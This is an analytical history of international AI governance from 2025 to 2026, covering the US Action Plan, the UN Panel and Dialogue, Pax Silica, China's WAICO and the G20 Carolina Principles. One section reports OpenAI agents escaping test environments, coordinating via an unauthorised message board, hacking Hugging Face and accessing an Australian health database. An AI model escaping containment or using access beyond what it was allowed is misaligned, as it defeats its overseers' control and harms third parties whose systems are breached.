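*America's AI Action Plan*, which Trump had ordered in January, appeared on 23 July 2025. Its three parts cover innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. It recommends actions for federal agencies, so it does not bind other countries or create new law.

The third part begins with a proposal that the government help American companies sell complete packages of chips, models and applications to friendly countries, so that those countries would not turn to Chinese suppliers. Trump signed an order the same day to set up the export programme. The plan also recommends stricter enforcement of controls on chips for China, and matching controls by allies. If allies do not adopt them, it suggests that Washington could use tariffs and other economic pressure.

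A separate passage deals with Chinese influence in international bodies. It lists the UN, the OECD, the G7, the G20 and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency for communications, among the organisations that have proposed frameworks for governing AI. The passage supports cooperation among like-minded countries, but says too many of these efforts have promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct with cultural agendas that Americans do not share. It also accuses Chinese companies of trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

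The complaint about codes of conduct breaks with the previous administration, which had helped turn the pledges it had secured from companies into the G7's code in 2023. The plan still directs the State and Commerce Departments to use the American position in these organisations to argue for approaches that favour innovation and resist authoritarian influence, and it does not recommend leaving any of them. Vance had asked for something similar in Paris.

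The plan also warns that the most powerful AI systems may soon create new national security risks, including help with cyberattacks and with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It assigns CAISI to test frontier models for these risks and recommends research on understanding and controlling AI systems. It also suggests using location checks on advanced chips to detect smuggling to forbidden countries. An international chip registry would need the same technology. The administration was therefore prepared to develop some verification tools for enforcing American export controls, but not for an agreement that would also cover American companies.

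### A panel and a dialogue, without a vote

On 26 August 2025, a month after the plan appeared, the General Assembly adopted a resolution creating the UN Scientific Panel and the UN Global Dialogue. Costa Rica and Spain had led the negotiations.

The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call for candidates, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation, so American experts cannot dominate the Panel even though American companies dominate frontier AI development. The Panel's main task is to review existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI and to publish an annual report, which is meant to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The Panel cannot test models or demand records from companies, and governments are free to ignore its findings.

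Each year, the Dialogue brings governments together with companies, researchers and campaigners. The resolution scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027, alongside existing UN events. The governments chairing each meeting write a summary of it. Neither the Dialogue nor the Panel covers military AI.

The resolution provides for less than the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI had wanted a year earlier. It sets up one dialogue a year instead of two, and leaves out the exchange on technical standards and the framework for sharing data. In the summer of 2025, Guterres published the voluntary funding options that the Compact had requested separately. Neither the advisory body nor the governments backed an agency with powers to monitor and enforce.

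The United States had reservations about the resolution but let the Assembly adopt it by consensus. American diplomats may have thought the new bodies too weak to be worth opposing, or may not have wanted to oppose something the United States had accepted in the Compact. Three months later, they did put their opposition on record with the resolutions on autonomous weapons and military AI, and in February 2026 the United States voted against the appointment of the Panel's first members.

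### The Security Council debate of 24 September 2025

South Korean President Lee Jae-myung chaired a Security Council debate on AI during the annual gathering of world leaders in September 2025, when South Korea held the council's presidency. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025) is an automatic transcript of the speeches.

Guterres opened by asking for human control over the use of force, including a binding ban by 2026 on autonomous weapons that operate without it. He also asked for "coherent global regulatory frameworks", protection against false information in conflicts, and help for countries that lack AI skills and computing power. He described the new Panel and Dialogue as practical tools that would give every country "a seat at the table". He cited nuclear arms control and aviation safety as cases in which governments had built institutions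 to handle a dangerous technology, but he did not repeat his 2023 proposal for an agency inspired by the IAEA.

Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, then told the Council that AI could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks in as little as five years, or perhaps ten. He said that scientists did not know how to design systems that would always follow instructions, and that in the extreme case humans could irreversibly lose control of AI. He said governments should plan for this even if the probability was small. He supported international red lines against unacceptable uses and asked for more research on verification, because countries that do not trust each other need agreements they can check.

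Michael Kratsios spoke for the United States after several other governments asked for stronger international rules. Panama's foreign minister wanted an international regulatory framework for developing and deploying AI, and Sierra Leone's wanted a global framework to limit the power of "a few countries and private companies." Kratsios described Trump's action plan and the military benefits of AI, and acknowledged that improper use could weaken deterrence and strengthen political control. He then said the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to impose central control of AI.

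Kratsios's exact words are in some doubt. The press usually quotes him as rejecting "centralized control and global governance of AI", which would cover global governance of every kind. The automatic transcript and the UN's press summary, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, both have "centralized control in global governance of AI". Under that wording, he rejected only a certain kind of governance, which would leave room for panels and discussions. These two documents do not settle the question, because automatic transcription can easily confuse "and" with "in" and neither document is an official record.

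The rest of the speech supports the broader reading, though not conclusively. Kratsios said that a good future with AI would come from free citizens, the "prudence and cooperation of statesmen" and independent, sovereign nations, not from "bureaucratic management". He argued that too much regulation encourages centralisation, stifles innovation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He called social equity, climate catastrophism and "so-called existential risk" ideological fixations. Bengio had raised that risk in the same meeting, but Kratsios did not respond to his evidence or mention the UN Panel or Dialogue.

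He offered trade instead. The United States would help allies and partners build their own "sovereign AI ecosystems" with American technology, and he asked the other members of the Council to pursue prosperity and security through "dealmaking and diplomacy". A country that accepted would gain access to very capable AI, but it would depend on American suppliers and have no say in how they developed their models.

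The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons with an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He said he hoped the UN could play a constructive role. The system would check compliance with an existing treaty, not check AI developers, but the proposal shows that the administration had no general objection to international verification or to the UN helping with it.

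The other main speakers all wanted the UN to do more about AI than the United States did, but they disagreed about what.

| Government | What its speaker supported | Role for the UN |
|---|---|---|
| China | Norms and technical standards based on broad consensus; human control of AI | A central one |
| Denmark | A cohesive global framework; human control of AI-enabled weapons | Further work by the Security Council, and use of AI in peacekeeping |
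| France | A common governance architecture based on international law and human rights | A rapid start for the Panel and Dialogue |
| Russia | Universal agreements negotiated by states | A coordinating one, but outside the Security Council |
| South Korea | Common global norms alongside national competition | New collective responses from the Security Council |
| United Kingdom | Testing by national institutes, and safeguards for military AI | Strengthening peace and security; no new body |
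| United States | National sovereignty and exports of American AI | None that involves central control |

China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, used the meeting to present his country as the defender of the UN. He welcomed the Panel and the Dialogue, promised 200 training programmes for developing countries and mentioned China's proposal for a global AI cooperation organisation. He also condemned "high fences around a small yard", a reference to American officials' phrase for their chip export restrictions. China gave up little by supporting a central role for the UN, since the bodies he praised had no power over Chinese companies either.

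Russia's delegate warned that a race for AI without enough attention to safety could pose an existential risk to humanity, the concern Kratsios had dismissed. But the delegate objected to discussing AI in the Security Council, where he thought Western states had too many seats, and complained that the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris meetings excluded most countries.

American allies' positions were closer to Washington's than the tone of the debate suggests. David Lammy, Britain's deputy prime minister, said that superintelligence was "on the horizon", but he called for "resilience", meaning that societies should learn to use AI safely. France and Denmark wanted common rules without proposing an authority to enforce them. Poland's president went further, suggesting that the Council could develop rules for AI in armed conflict and enforce limits on its use against people. None of them called for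 international inspection of frontier developers. Kratsios was rejecting a form of control that America's allies had not requested, although some smaller states would probably have welcomed it.

### The network drops "safety" from its name

While American officials argued against global governance, CAISI kept working with foreign institutes. On 18 September 2025, six days before the Council debate, Britain and the United States signed a technology agreement that included a partnership between their two institutes. The institutes would develop ways to measure what the most advanced models can do and would exchange staff. That month, OpenAI and Anthropic also described security tests that both institutes had run on their systems. Washington reportedly paused the wider agreement in December because of trade disputes.

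The International Network of AI Safety Institutes also survived under another name. Its founders had wanted "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety", according to the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). Members met in San Diego in early December 2025 and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. In the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations*, the members described the change as a "re-focus" that reflected their long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

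MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) reported that the network had dropped the word from its name. By then neither the American nor the British institute had "safety" in its name, so the network's old name no longer described two of its most important members. The public explanation does not mention American pressure, and Britain had dropped the word before the United States did, so Washington may not have demanded the change.

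The institutes' work changed less than the name, since their first joint exercise, in 2024, was already a study of measurement. The new name does not commit members to a view about which risks matter or what governments should do when a model performs badly, which probably made it easier for CAISI to stay.

The United States was still a member when the institutes met in Seoul in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. The institutes produced shared guidance on evaluating advanced models. The guidance is voluntary for developers, and members do not have to act on test results.

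## January to August 2026: the UN panel, New Delhi and rival coalitions

In February 2026, a month after Trump ordered withdrawal from the IPCC, American officials turned down two international reviews of AI research within nine days. They then endorsed a declaration at a summit in New Delhi, and by June they had recruited more than 20 partners for a coalition on chips, minerals and AI exports. The UN opened its first Global Dialogue in Geneva in July. Ten days later, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up an AI organisation that China had proposed.

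### Two scientific reviews

The second *International AI Safety Report*, published on 3 February, found that evidence for several risks had grown and that methods of managing them were improving but still inadequate. The report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, confirmed that the United States had declined to back it. The United States had backed the first edition a year earlier, though scientists had prepared that one almost entirely while Biden was president. China, India, Israel and Japan were among the countries that nominated advisers for the new edition. The advisers gave only technical feedback, according to Bengio (2026). The report recommends no policies, so backing it would not have committed the United States to any rule.

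On 12 February the General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the UN Scientific Panel. The United States had let the Assembly create the Panel by consensus the previous August, but it asked for a recorded vote on the appointments. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The other 72 member states did not vote. The Republic reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. Ukraine supported the Panel and abstained only because of its Russian expert, whose links to a state-owned bank it considered a possible conflict of interest.

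The American representative expressed a "strong objection" to the Panel "as currently constituted". She called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She argued that the UN should focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

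Her main complaint was probably that the UN was working on AI at all, since she objected to both the Panel and the Dialogue, and the Dialogue has no appointed experts. The phrase "as currently constituted" could still refer to the people on the list, whom Guterres had picked from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Her warning about regulation makes more sense as a worry about later steps, since the Panel can only review research, but governments could cite its findings when they propose rules, as they have used the IPCC's in climate negotiations.

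Several governments shared some of the concern about quality without opposing the Panel. Britain asked the Panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements. Israel and South Korea joined a European Union statement that welcomed the Panel and called on its members to uphold its independence. Uruguay, speaking for China and the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, regretted that anyone had called a vote.

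### A declaration Washington could endorse

Representatives of more than 100 countries met in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February for the fourth AI summit, after Bletchley, Seoul and Paris. Kratsios led the American delegation. His statement to the Security Council in September could be read as rejecting only centralised control. His New Delhi speech, published as *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), rules out that reading: "We totally reject global governance of AI." He said that AI governance had to serve particular people and so "must be local", and he complained that the UN Global Dialogue, which had not yet met, maintained "a general atmosphere of fear".

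Kratsios wanted an American law to protect children, workers and intellectual property, and he preferred rules for particular uses and industries to general rules for AI. But he argued that policy focused on "speculative risks" protects established companies and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy.

He offered those countries American technology and help with financing and using it. He said it was unrealistic for any country to build every component of AI at home, from chips to applications. He defined "real AI sovereignty" as owning and using the best technology available, which he described as American. He named lack of money and lack of technical skill as two further barriers for poorer countries. To help with financing, the Export-Import Bank, the US International Development Finance Corporation and other American agencies had started AI programmes, alongside a new World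 Bank fund. To help with technical skill, a Tech Prosperity Corps within the Peace Corps would send volunteers to help buyers use AI in public services. A National Champions Initiative would integrate local companies' products into American systems.

There was demand for the offer. According to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, many panellists in New Delhi accepted that few countries have the scale to develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run, and preferred to focus on specific national needs. American companies also had foreign users to retain. Kratsios said that more than three-quarters of the billion people using the leading American AI platforms were outside the United States.

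More than 85 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the summit's non-binding declaration, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*. Few Chinese participants attended, however, because the summit overlapped with the Lunar New Year.

A year earlier the United States had refused the Paris statement, which was also not binding, so the lack of legal force cannot explain the change. The wording on safety is a better explanation. A passage quoted by MeriTalk, an American news site on government technology, stresses "the importance of security in AI systems, industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that "enable innovation", which MeriTalk noted matched the Trump administration's positions. The passage gives companies the leading role in safety and names no specific danger, whereas the Bletchley Declaration had warned of catastrophic harm. Kratsios had told the summit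 that putting one's own people first did not mean joining "purely symbolic" international efforts, but his government was evidently willing to join such an effort when it agreed with the message.

### Pax Silica

In December 2025, the United States founded the Pax Silica coalition with Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), the coalition aims to make partners less dependent on vulnerable supply chains for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres.

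The *Pax Silica Declaration* is a short statement of intentions. Its signatories "encourage" partnerships on everything from mineral refining to frontier models, and say they will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. They also want to counter overcapacity and dumping (selling abroad at unfairly low prices) and to cooperate in enforcing their own policies to protect sensitive technologies. The declaration does not name China, but American complaints about overcapacity and dumping are usually about Chinese industry. It creates no governing body or procedure for resolving disputes.

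Pax Silica grew at its second summit, in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who designed it, announced that Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and the European Commission had joined. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama were to sign that week, bringing the total to 22 signatories, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). ITIF counted 25 by August.

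Many of these governments had also supported the UN Panel in February. South Korea, a founder of Pax Silica, joined the statement welcoming the Panel. The European Union, which has one of the world's strictest AI laws, supported the Panel and then signed the Pax Silica Declaration. In *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (European Commission, 2026), the Commission cited the security of chip supplies and new opportunities for European business. The EU could sign without changing its AI law because the declaration does not cover what governments may require of AI developers.

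A separate text that 35 governments signed at the June summit does address regulation. American officials called it the Declaration on AI Opportunity, but its formal title is the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. The signatories support "pro-innovation regulation" and aim for a "pro-growth regulatory environment". They also plan joint research on energy, minerals and chips, and want private investment to flow across borders. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) described the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. That somewhat overstates it, because the statement sets no limit on regulation and a government could argue that its existing rules already promote growth. Neither Pax Silica text contains the words "safety" or "risk".

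The phrase "innovation sovereignty" comes from Helberg's speech introducing the statement. He contrasted it with "digital sovereignty", the belief that a country should build and control every layer of its own technology. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that Helberg measured sovereignty by "the ability to contribute to tomorrow's breakthroughs". In his account, governments would create good conditions for entrepreneurs and researchers, and each country would specialise in what it does well and trade with trusted partners for the rest.

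This standard is more demanding than the one Kratsios had offered in New Delhi, which a country could meet by owning and using good technology. Japan and the Netherlands can plausibly claim to meet the new one because they make machines that chip factories need, but a country that sells copper and buys access to a chatbot would find that harder.

At the same summit, Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau called AI global governance a "myth" that "we must dispel", and said it was developing at the UN and in China's planned organisation. The UN Dialogue was due to open less than two weeks later, and China and its partners signed their organisation's founding agreement ten days after that.

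That same month, an American export-control directive had weakened the case for relying on trusted partners. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*, the directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. A hospital or ministry in an allied country would have lost, without warning, any service it had built on either model. Brookings concluded that a country in this position can remain formally sovereign but lose practical control over infrastructure it depends on.

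Partners had also received few concrete benefits by the summer. ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* found few results apart from the June statement, though it praised a project with Stanford University to develop training for AI work. It warned that Pax Silica would fail to reduce the influence of China and Russia unless partners clearly benefited from it.

### The UN Global Dialogue in Geneva

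The UN Global Dialogue first met on 6 and 7 July, 11 days after Landau's speech. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. The American campaign against the Dialogue had therefore not persuaded many governments to stay away. The EU's statement to the meeting, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), called it the first dedicated meeting on AI governance for all UN members.

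The UN Scientific Panel presented its first annual report on the opening morning, less than five months after the Assembly appointed its members. Ministers and others then discussed how to spread the benefits of AI and narrow the gaps between countries.

The session produced a non-binding summary by its two chairs, El Salvador and Estonia. It covers human rights, child protection and international cooperation, but its main theme is inequality. According to CADE, the summary stresses moving beyond access to AI towards the capacity "to develop, shape and govern" it, and records calls for more investment in computing power, data and skills. Kratsios had told developing countries to start by quickly adopting the best technology on sale. Many governments in Geneva evidently wanted more than that, but the Dialogue has no money to give them. The next session is due in New York in May 2027.

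Assessments of the meeting were favourable but modest. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, called it a rare opportunity as other ways for countries to cooperate were disappearing. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) pointed out that advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities remain concentrated in the United States and China. A discussion cannot change that unless one of those governments, or its companies, decides to share more.

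### China's organisation

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI cooperation organisation when he opened the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after Trump's action plan appeared. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported that he wanted countries to work together so that AI would serve everyone. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with Guterres present.

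President Xi Jinping opened the 2026 conference the next day. Representatives of 102 countries and international organisations attended, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes and seminars over five years. He also promised cooperation centres with six regional and political groupings, including the African Union, and a Chinese AI weather-warning system that 30 countries could use. If the training places were split evenly among the 134 members of the Group of 77, each would get about seven a year.

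Unlike the Pax Silica texts, the Shanghai documents discuss danger at length. Xi called for AI to stay under human control and for measures to "forestall loss of control". The conference's closing statement, reproduced in BRICS Africa Channel's *2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference & High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2026), called on leading AI companies to develop their models prudently and guard against systemic risks, and supported the UN Panel and Dialogue. But Xi also urged countries to oppose "over stretching the national security concept" in AI, presumably a reference to American chip controls. Neither he nor the statement proposed inspections of Chinese companies.

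Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of a governance initiative that Xi announced in 2023. He added that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His presence gave the new organisation some of the UN's legitimacy, although its agreement makes it a body independent of the UN that follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

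Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, bringing the total to 37: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 16 signatories in Asia, counting Russia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The list includes Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but not India or any member of the G7 or the European Union.

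By November the agreement had 38 signatories. It takes effect once three states have ratified it, and on 6 November China became the first to do so, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). WAICO has a headquarters city and a founding text, but it will not legally exist until two more states ratify the agreement.

**Powers.** The WAICO agreement covers only civilian AI, according to an article-by-article analysis by the Greek legal scholar Konstantinos Magliveras (2026). WAICO is to train people, match countries that need AI with members that can supply it, encourage open-source development, and help members align their strategies, rules and technical standards. Magliveras lists no function that would let it inspect a developer, block a model or punish a breach. He thinks it could one day produce binding principles, but for now it would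 be a development agency with a role in standards.

WAICO's members decide by consensus in a Council. If they cannot reach consensus, two-thirds of those present and voting can adopt a decision, provided that two-thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, the quorum would be 26, and 18 votes could be enough. China would have no formal veto, but it would still have plenty of influence as the host, the founder and by far the strongest AI developer among the signatories. If only three states had ratified, two could form a quorum, and Magliveras warns that WAICO might then amount to a bilateral arrangement.

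WAICO's members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, a UN agency, which sorts countries into ten classes and has a separate class for the least developed. The Council may also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if the money does not distort WAICO's aims, and WAICO can earn revenue from joint projects. The agreement leaves the amounts to be settled later. A member can leave after giving a year's notice but still owes any unpaid contributions.

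### Three offers to countries without frontier models

Most governments will never host a frontier AI developer. By August 2026 they could seek help from the United States, the UN or China, each of which offered something different.

| | Pax Silica and American exports | UN Panel and Dialogue | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | The strongest models and chips, with loans to buy them | None | Open-source models, with help in using them |
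| Skills | Volunteers and some training | Shared advice and research | Training places in Chinese programmes |
| Say in the rules | Each country regulates at home; none over American developers | A voice in discussions that bind nobody | One vote in the Council; none over Chinese developers |
| Main drawback | Washington can cut off access | No budget for chips or computing power | Few members with advanced AI apart from China |

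On technology alone, the American offer is the best, because American companies make the leading models and design most of the chips that run them. But customers usually reach those models through a company's servers, which is why a single directive could shut foreign users out in June. Kratsios promised foreign buyers their own data centres ("They build it; it's yours") and also recommended American open-source models. Both would give some protection, but neither would guarantee access to the newest closed models.

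Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so a country that has downloaded one can keep running it whatever Beijing or Washington later decides, although it still needs chips. The models are some months behind the leading American ones, which matters little for translating school textbooks but more for defending a power grid against attack. Countries can download the models without joining WAICO, so membership mainly adds training, contacts and a vote. SESEC also doubts whether members will shape WAICO's standards or simply adopt Chinese ones.

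For a small country, the UN's main attraction is independent information from the Panel's experts, who do not represent their governments. The UN cannot offer chips or models, but a ministry choosing between an American and a Chinese supplier could use an assessment that neither supplier wrote. Every UN member can also take part without choosing a side, which neither coalition can promise.

Some governments are accepting offers from more than one coalition. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the meetings of those months as a split between the two powers, which fits the leading members of each coalition but not Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan was due to sign the Pax Silica Declaration in the last week of June and became a founding member of WAICO three weeks later, when its president praised China's leadership. It has minerals that both sides want,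 and neither coalition's text forbids joining the other.

Kenya signed the WAICO agreement too, and it was a founding member of the network of testing institutes that the United States launched in 2024. That network gives Kenya a role in developing methods for testing advanced models, and none of the three offers includes such a role.

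## September to December 2026: new calls for a global body and the American answer

Until the summer of 2026, the United States had mostly declined to endorse the AI bodies other governments were creating, but in September it asked those governments not to create any more. Within about three weeks, leaders from 20 states and the European Commission had called on UN members to explore a new institution for frontier models, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Security Council that governments needed to intervene.

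### The American request at Chapel Hill

The United States holds the G20 presidency in 2026, so American officials host its meetings and write the first drafts. On 1 and 2 September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Michael Kratsios hosted G20 ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. A White House official told Reuters that Washington would press other members not to create new organisations to regulate AI development, according to Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026).

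Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, considered the request effective because it was procedural. Governments that disagree about what AI rules should contain might still agree to put off creating a body to write them. But the Americans also brought guidance on the content of rules, the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies. Kratsios told the ministers that governments "should not treat every emerging technology as a first-of-its-kind policy problem". Supporters of an AI agency think frontier models are such a problem, because earlier technologies could not pursue aims their operators had not chosen.

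The guest list included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Elon Musk, who joined by video, complained that European Union policy "inhibits progress". Reuters observed that the American goals largely matched those of the biggest AI companies, which want less regulation worldwide or a role in writing it. But the companies were not entirely united. Amodei and Hassabis had already asked for a US-led alliance to set AI rules, and Altman asked the Security Council later that month for international action.

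Competition with China gave Washington another reason to act. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Reuters that Chinese open-weight models had made the administration more anxious to keep other countries within the American "tech ecosystem". If a foreign rule delayed an American model, customers might download a Chinese one instead.

Canada planned to argue for balancing innovation with "public trust and safety". Its trade war with the United States may have made Ottawa more willing to disagree in public. Stan also pointed to a warning that week from the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system for the G20. The chair told finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability. The Board is the kind of multilateral body that Washington was asking governments not to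 create for AI.

### What the ministers agreed

The G20 ministers adopted a statement and the Carolina Principles by consensus. Lutnick called this "a historic moment of unity" in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). In the statement, the ministers call on members to make their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty" over emerging technologies, but to leave room for international talks. The G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) contains the same sentence.

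Washington did not get the promise it had asked for, because neither text commits governments not to create or join an AI body. The sentence is closer to the American view, since it assigns governance to national governments and mentions international discussion only as something to allow. Still, a German official could cite it in support of the UN Global Dialogue, and an American official could cite it against an inspectorate.

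The texts contain very little about danger. The word "safety" appears once in the ministerial statement, in a passage on comparing product test data between trading partners, and never in the Carolina Principles. The principles mention public trust, which Canada's phrase paired with safety, but as a means to wider adoption. The ministers acknowledged the G20's 2019 AI principles, which call for safe systems, so they did not withdraw that older commitment.

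They affirmed that consumers will determine through free market competition which AI models best meet their needs. Competition works for qualities that buyers can observe, such as accuracy or price, but it works badly for the risks that advocates of oversight worry about most, because the person harmed by a cyberattack or an engineered pathogen is usually not the customer who chose the model.

The Carolina Principles are 24 voluntary aims that cover a technology from research through testing to general use. Under these principles, governments should first apply their existing rules for each sector, then limit any new regulation to "novel considerations" that existing law cannot handle. They should also weigh the opportunity cost of delay, meaning the benefits people lose while they wait for a product. The principles also call for international cooperation to be voluntary and to support the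 development and adoption of technology.

This approach suits AI products with a known use. A medical regulator can assess a program that reads X-rays, and it knows more about hospitals than a general AI agency would. But a frontier model in training doesn't belong to a sector yet, and neither does an agent that escapes from a test. A government could therefore argue that loss of control is one of the novel considerations that justify new regulation, and that regulating it follows the principles. The principles discourage general AI laws but leave more room for laws about the most capable models.

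It is unclear how many members the consensus covers, because the texts were issued on behalf of the ministers "who assembled in Chapel Hill". The Chinese embassy had not told Reuters whether its government would attend, and Trump had said in November 2025 that he would not invite South Africa to the 2026 leaders' summit.

### Agents that escaped from their tests

In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of the company's test environments. Agents are programs that carry out tasks with little human supervision. These agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. The ministers' texts do not mention the incident, although it had already made loss of control a more practical concern. The UN Scientific Panel described it in a brief published as the General Assembly opened in September, according to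 the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

On 23 September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. The incident is a good example of the cross-border harm that advocates of international oversight describe, because the Australian government had no part in supervising OpenAI, an American company.

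The Hugging Face attack is weaker evidence for testing before release, a popular remedy. Such testing would not have prevented the attack, because the agents got out during testing. Rules for isolating systems under test might have prevented it, and a duty to report serious incidents promptly would have warned other possible targets. One of the Carolina Principles recommends faster approval for pilot projects on the grounds that supervised environments carry lower risk. The July escape shows that supervision during a test can fail, although a pilot scheme for delivery drones differs from a sealed computer network.

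In early September Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, was among those in the industry who warned publicly about the pace of AI development. The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, explained his reaction in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) by saying that the government would have intervened if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made. Norway can intervene against an arms manufacturer on its own territory but not against a developer in San Francisco, and Støre contacted other leaders.

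### A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September Støre and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal with three sets of requests, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It cites AI systems that have bypassed testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems.

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
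2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also see that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should use the mechanisms they already have and "explore creating an international institution". It would set standards, make verification possible and call governments together when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

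The signatories addressed the demand for mandatory testing to companies and did not propose who would make it mandatory. If a company tests its own model under its own protocol, that is a voluntary commitment like the ones 16 developers made in Seoul in 2024. The demand would be stronger than that only if a government passed a law or the proposed institution set a standard that governments enforced. The demand also concerns deployment, so a developer could argue that it does not cover a model used only by the company's own staff.

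Some press accounts made the third request sound firmer than it is. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, described a body that would "verify compliance". The actual wording is "enable verification", which an institution might do just by publishing test methods or training national inspectors. The power to convene states is also modest. Governments would meet once a model crossed a threshold, but the institution could not stop the model's developer. The signatories did not propose thresholds or explain who would measure a model against them.

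In the announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), Stubb encouraged UN members to act to give the world international institutions able to do these jobs, whereas the joint text asks them only to explore the idea. The softer wording probably helped attract more signatories. Støre said that the most advanced models had to develop at a speed that allowed people to keep control of them, but the appeal does not ask for a slowdown.

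Reports differ on the number of signatories. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) gave "over 20 leaders", and Stanciuc counted 21 countries plus the European Commission. The Finnish president's website lists 22 names, including Finland's president and prime minister and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. That makes 20 states and the Commission at launch. Stanciuc may have counted Finland twice, or another country may have joined by the next day, since the appeal remained open.

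The 20 states were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. The list includes members of both of the summer's rival coalitions. Australia, Germany, the Netherlands and Singapore belong to Pax Silica, Kenya and South Africa signed the agreement for China's organisation, and Kazakhstan did both. Joining the American supply chain coalition evidently did not commit a government to the American view of oversight.

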